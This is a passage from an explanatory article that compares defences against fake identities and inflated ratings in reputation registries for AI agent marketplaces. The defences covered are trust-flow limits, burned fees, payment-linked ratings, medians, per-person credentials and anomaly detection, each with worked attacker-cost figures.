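The reservation prevents two payments from relying on the same trust at the same time. If honest agents have two links into an attacker's group, each with a limit of $10, the group's fakes can together hold at most $20 of honest agents' unsettled payments. Without the reservation, 100 fakes with a score of $9 each could collect $900.

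What happens next depends on the buyer's feedback:

- Positive feedback releases the reserved trust and adds a direct link from the buyer to the provider, worth the amount of the payment.
- Neutral feedback, or none before the deadline, releases the reserved trust and adds nothing.
- Negative feedback permanently removes the reserved trust from every link on the route.

The researchers built a trust network of 1,055 agents and 1,628 links from Ethereum transactions between January and August 2026. They then added up to 10,000 fakes behind chosen groups. Under two simple policies that set payment limits from an agent's global reputation, 10,000 fakes could receive 10,000 times as much as one. Under AgentValve, the total stayed the same regardless of the number of fakes. This confirms that the mechanism works as the proof requires. However, the researchers designed the attacks themselves, and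 no live market has used the system.

The limit also blocks honest payments. On the Ethereum network, the system could approve only half of 100 sample payments, even with routes of up to ten links. For 44 of the others, the network didn't contain enough trust by any route. In a much denser artificial network of 8,192 agents, the system approved every payment. Approving the simplest kind of payment costs about $0.04 to $0.21 on Ethereum, which is more than the median x402 payment of one cent.

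#### What money can still buy

An attacker can earn more trust by doing good work. If it starts with $20 of trust and completes a $20 job to the buyer's satisfaction, it gets the $20 back and gains a new link worth another $20. A rich attacker could use its money to sell excellent translations below cost for a year and then steal up to the much larger limit, though fake identities wouldn't help it do so.

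The limit also caps only the losses possible at any one time, not the total. If buyers don't notice the fraud before the deadline, the contract restores the trust and the attacker can steal another $20. The researchers suggest different deadlines for different services, because a longer deadline also ties up honest agents' trust.

A malicious buyer can also do damage by paying honest providers until it has earned a place in the network, then routing payments through honest agents and leaving negative feedback to destroy the trust between them. With routes of up to ten links, it can destroy at most $9 of trust for every $1 it has paid to honest agents. This limits the ratio but not the total, so a buyer with $1 million could in principle destroy up to $9 million of trust. The buyer could lose much less than $1 million if the services were useful or the providers gave refunds.

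#### How newcomers get in

The system starts from a set of agents assumed to be honest, called trust roots. A new provider can pay a nonrefundable fee and receive an equal amount of trust from a root. An attacker who pays $5 can steal at most $5 using that trust, so splitting the fee among many fake identities brings no advantage. An honest newcomer can reuse the $5 of trust after every successful job.

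New buyers can make a first payment through a root without any trust of their own. The roots sell only a limited amount of trust, so an attacker cannot buy an unlimited amount, but a rich competitor could buy the whole allowance and keep other newcomers out until the next one. Somebody also has to choose the roots, which makes the market less open than a registry that anyone can join on equal terms.

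A minimum stake is no longer necessary to limit what a ring can steal at one time. It could still deter theft, and could be smaller because the registry would know the maximum gain. If a ring can steal at most $20, and the registry catches half of all thieves and slashes half of each stake, a stake of about $76 locked for 90 days is enough to deter theft. The stake wouldn't have to rise with the size of the ring. Proving that a provider didn't deliver is also usually easier than proving who owns it.

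### Reputation paid for in lost fees

A registry can also make fakes unprofitable by giving reputation only in return for fees that nobody gets back. *Proof of Useful Attestation* derives a minimum cost for this. In its design, validators gain reputation by adding signed statements to the ledger, in proportion to the fees the senders pay. Whoever set up that type of statement receives part of the fee.

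One principal can act as sender, recipient and validator. It then pays the fee to itself and keeps the reputation it earns as validator, so the reputation is free unless another rule prevents this.

The remedy is to send a fixed share of every fee to an address from which nobody can spend. The attacker then loses at least:

loss = τ × Δr / (η × α)

Here τ is the share of fees burned (recommended value 0.5), Δr is the reputation gained, η is the reputation earned per unit of fees (0.001), and α is the share of that reputation that goes to the validator who adds the statement (0.7). At these values, an attacker must pay 10,000 units in fees to gain 7 points, the full range of the scale. It gets 5,000 back and loses the rest.

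Validators who vote on a statement share the remaining 30 per cent of the reputation, so a group does slightly better than a single attacker. If four of twelve validators collude, each loses about 4,516 units. Together they still lose about 18,000, so adding identities doesn't eliminate the loss.

The bound weakens if the attacker recovers any of the burned money. If the blockchain shared that money among validators in proportion to their stakes, an attacker with a third of the stake would recover a third of it and lose 3,333 units instead of 5,000. A simulation reproduces the formula almost exactly, but it uses the same scoring rule as the proof, so it checks the algebra and not how attackers would behave.

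An agent registry could burn a share of every payment that counts towards a score. Suppose an agent needs $1,000 of recorded payments to reach a score that brings in an extra $500. If the registry burned 1 per cent, an attacker who faked the payments would lose only $10. To make the attack unprofitable, the registry would have to burn half of every payment, including those from honest customers. If the same score required $50,000 of payments, burning 1 per cent would be enough.

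When earning a valuable score takes that much business, burned fees can replace the minimum stake as a defence against faked histories. They work without proof that the accounts share an owner, and an attacker can't reduce them by borrowing cheaply or reusing a deposit. But an attacker who doesn't need to make a profit can still pay them, and the registry can't use a burned fee to punish later theft.

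### Tying ratings to payments

Xiong and colleagues recommend several repairs to ERC-8004 but leave building and testing them to others. One is to require every rating to refer to an interaction that others can verify, such as a settled x402 payment. Applied strictly, this rule would exclude nearly all existing ratings, since only 0.6 per cent of those on Base cite a payment. As a first step, the registry could instead record whether each rating has such evidence and report the two groups separately.

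This would stop people from rating agents they have never paid, but it would hardly slow an attacker who pays its own agent. Ten payments between the attacker's own wallets would cost 17 cents in fees, at the average of 1.7 cents each that the Circle researchers use.

Weighting ratings by the amount paid, another of the recommendations, has the same weakness. An attacker can send the same $100 back and forth until it has recorded $10,000 of business, for a few dollars in fees. Evidence of payment becomes useful when the system also checks where the payer's other money went, as *Anduin* does, or burns part of each payment. By itself, such evidence can't replace a stake or make it much smaller.

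### Medians instead of means

Xiong and colleagues recommend a fixed scale for each kind of rating, which would rule out extreme values such as −155,000. They also propose replacing the mean with the median, but the median does little against a large number of ordinary-looking ratings. If an agent has ten ratings of 80, adding ten ratings of 100 raises both its median and its mean to 90. An eleventh rating of 100 raises the median to 100 but the mean to only 90.5.

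Using the median rating and limiting how many ratings one identity can contribute forces an attacker to use many identities. If each identity requires a stake, the attacker's total stake grows with the number of identities, so the stake is still needed alongside the median.

### One limit per principal

The strongest of the recommended repairs is to limit the influence of each principal instead of each address. If 20 fake clients have the same owner and the score counts them as one, the attacker gains nothing from 19 of the 20 stakes. The registry could also charge more for each extra identity, but only if it knows who owns each one.

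Xiong and colleagues suggest grouping reviewers by the source of their first funds or by a verified identity. Their filter would also extend the ban on rating one's own agent to every wallet in the owner's group. Funding records are a weak basis for this grouping, because they may make customers of one exchange look like a single person and fail to link the wallets of a careful attacker. *Proof of Useful Attestation* estimates that hiding the connection costs about 30 tokens when moving 1,000 tokens through three intermediate addresses, with a mixing service taking 1 per cent each time.

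Verified identity requires a check by someone outside the registry. In a proof-of-personhood system, an issuer checks that an applicant is a real person who hasn't enrolled before, for example with an identity document or an iris scan, and gives them a credential they can use without revealing their name. To register, the person sends the registry a cryptographic proof that they hold a valid credential, along with a code that is always the same for that person in that registry. If they try to register again as a second reviewer, the repeated code reveals the duplicate. For a company, the credential might be an entry in an official business register.

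A per-person limit makes an attacker's wealth matter less, because spending more doesn't turn one person into two. But people can rent out their credentials. Amazon reviewers who received a commission for a fake review got $6.24 on average. At that price, an attacker could hire 20 people for about $125 to gain $500. Hiring them does bring outsiders into the ring, so a reward for informants might then work. Companies can be even easier to multiply than people, since one owner can set up many shell companies. A government may also be able to issue documents for people who don't exist.

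Requiring a credential makes entry considerably less open. The issuer can refuse people, make mistakes or shut down, and someone without the right documents may have no way in. An AI agent that acts without a person or company behind it couldn't qualify. Forty honest agents run by one firm would have to share a single limit. *Anduin* also points out that the credential shows only who is behind an agent, not whether it translates well.

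A registry could reduce the damage by letting anyone list an agent but counting ratings only from reviewers who have a credential or post a stake. People who couldn't or wouldn't identify themselves could still rate agents by posting a stake. The attacker would choose whichever option was cheaper, so the stake for reviewers without a credential couldn't be lower than before.

### Looking for unusual patterns

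When an attacker can afford the stakes, Ruan and Zhang rely on anomaly detection, such as a check for jobs spread too evenly among an agent's partners. Xiong and colleagues detected groups of reviewers that moved from agent to agent giving the same scores and labels, and reviewers that rated one agent repeatedly. The detector in *Proof of Useful Attestation* looks for validators who add unusually many statements from addresses connected to their own, or who favour high-fee types of statement set up by accounts funded from the same source.

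Honest agents can produce all of these patterns. A program may divide translation jobs equally among ten suppliers. An automated service that tests every agent in a registry will reuse the same labels. A company that uses its own agents will have many jobs between connected addresses.

A detector that flagged every wallet that made one burst of payments and then went silent would be useless, because about 97 per cent of the buyers in the 90-day x402 data made no payment in the next 30 days. Some of those buyers may have been fakes.

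False alarms also build up over time. The design for signed statements aims for a false-alarm rate of at most 1 per cent per epoch (about four hours). If the rate were 1 per cent for each validator and epochs were independent, an honest validator would have an 84 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in a month. Validators would have 14 epochs, or a little over two days, to appeal.

Nobody knows yet how many attackers such a detector would catch. Its false-alarm calculation assumes that connections form at random, but real transaction networks usually have a few very busy addresses and many quiet ones. Tests with artificial traffic didn't produce a reliable detection rate either. In the simulations, the detector caught attackers who used a small pool of addresses but missed those who spread the same activity over a large pool, which is easier for attackers with more money.

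Capable agents make imitation easier still. The ledger is public, so an attacker can copy the timing, amounts and partners of a real translation agent and change the details enough to avoid an exact match. Current agents can write a program to do this, since it is ordinary software work. The result is a small version of the copied network in Cheng and Friedman's argument. The shape of the traffic alone gives a detector no basis for flagging the copy but not the original.

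A detector can work better by using information the attacker can't copy, such as whether any of the money came from a customer the buyer already trusts. It also needs to keep changing, because an attacker who knows the rules can test a ring against them before using it. *Proof of Useful Attestation* calls this an "arms race" and treats detection as a backup for its burned fees.

Detection can lower the minimum stake but can't replace it, and the size of the reduction depends on what happens after an alarm. In the earlier example, detection with slashing lowered the minimum from $2,028 to $95, while freezing the agent's reputation without slashing lowered it only to $1,014.
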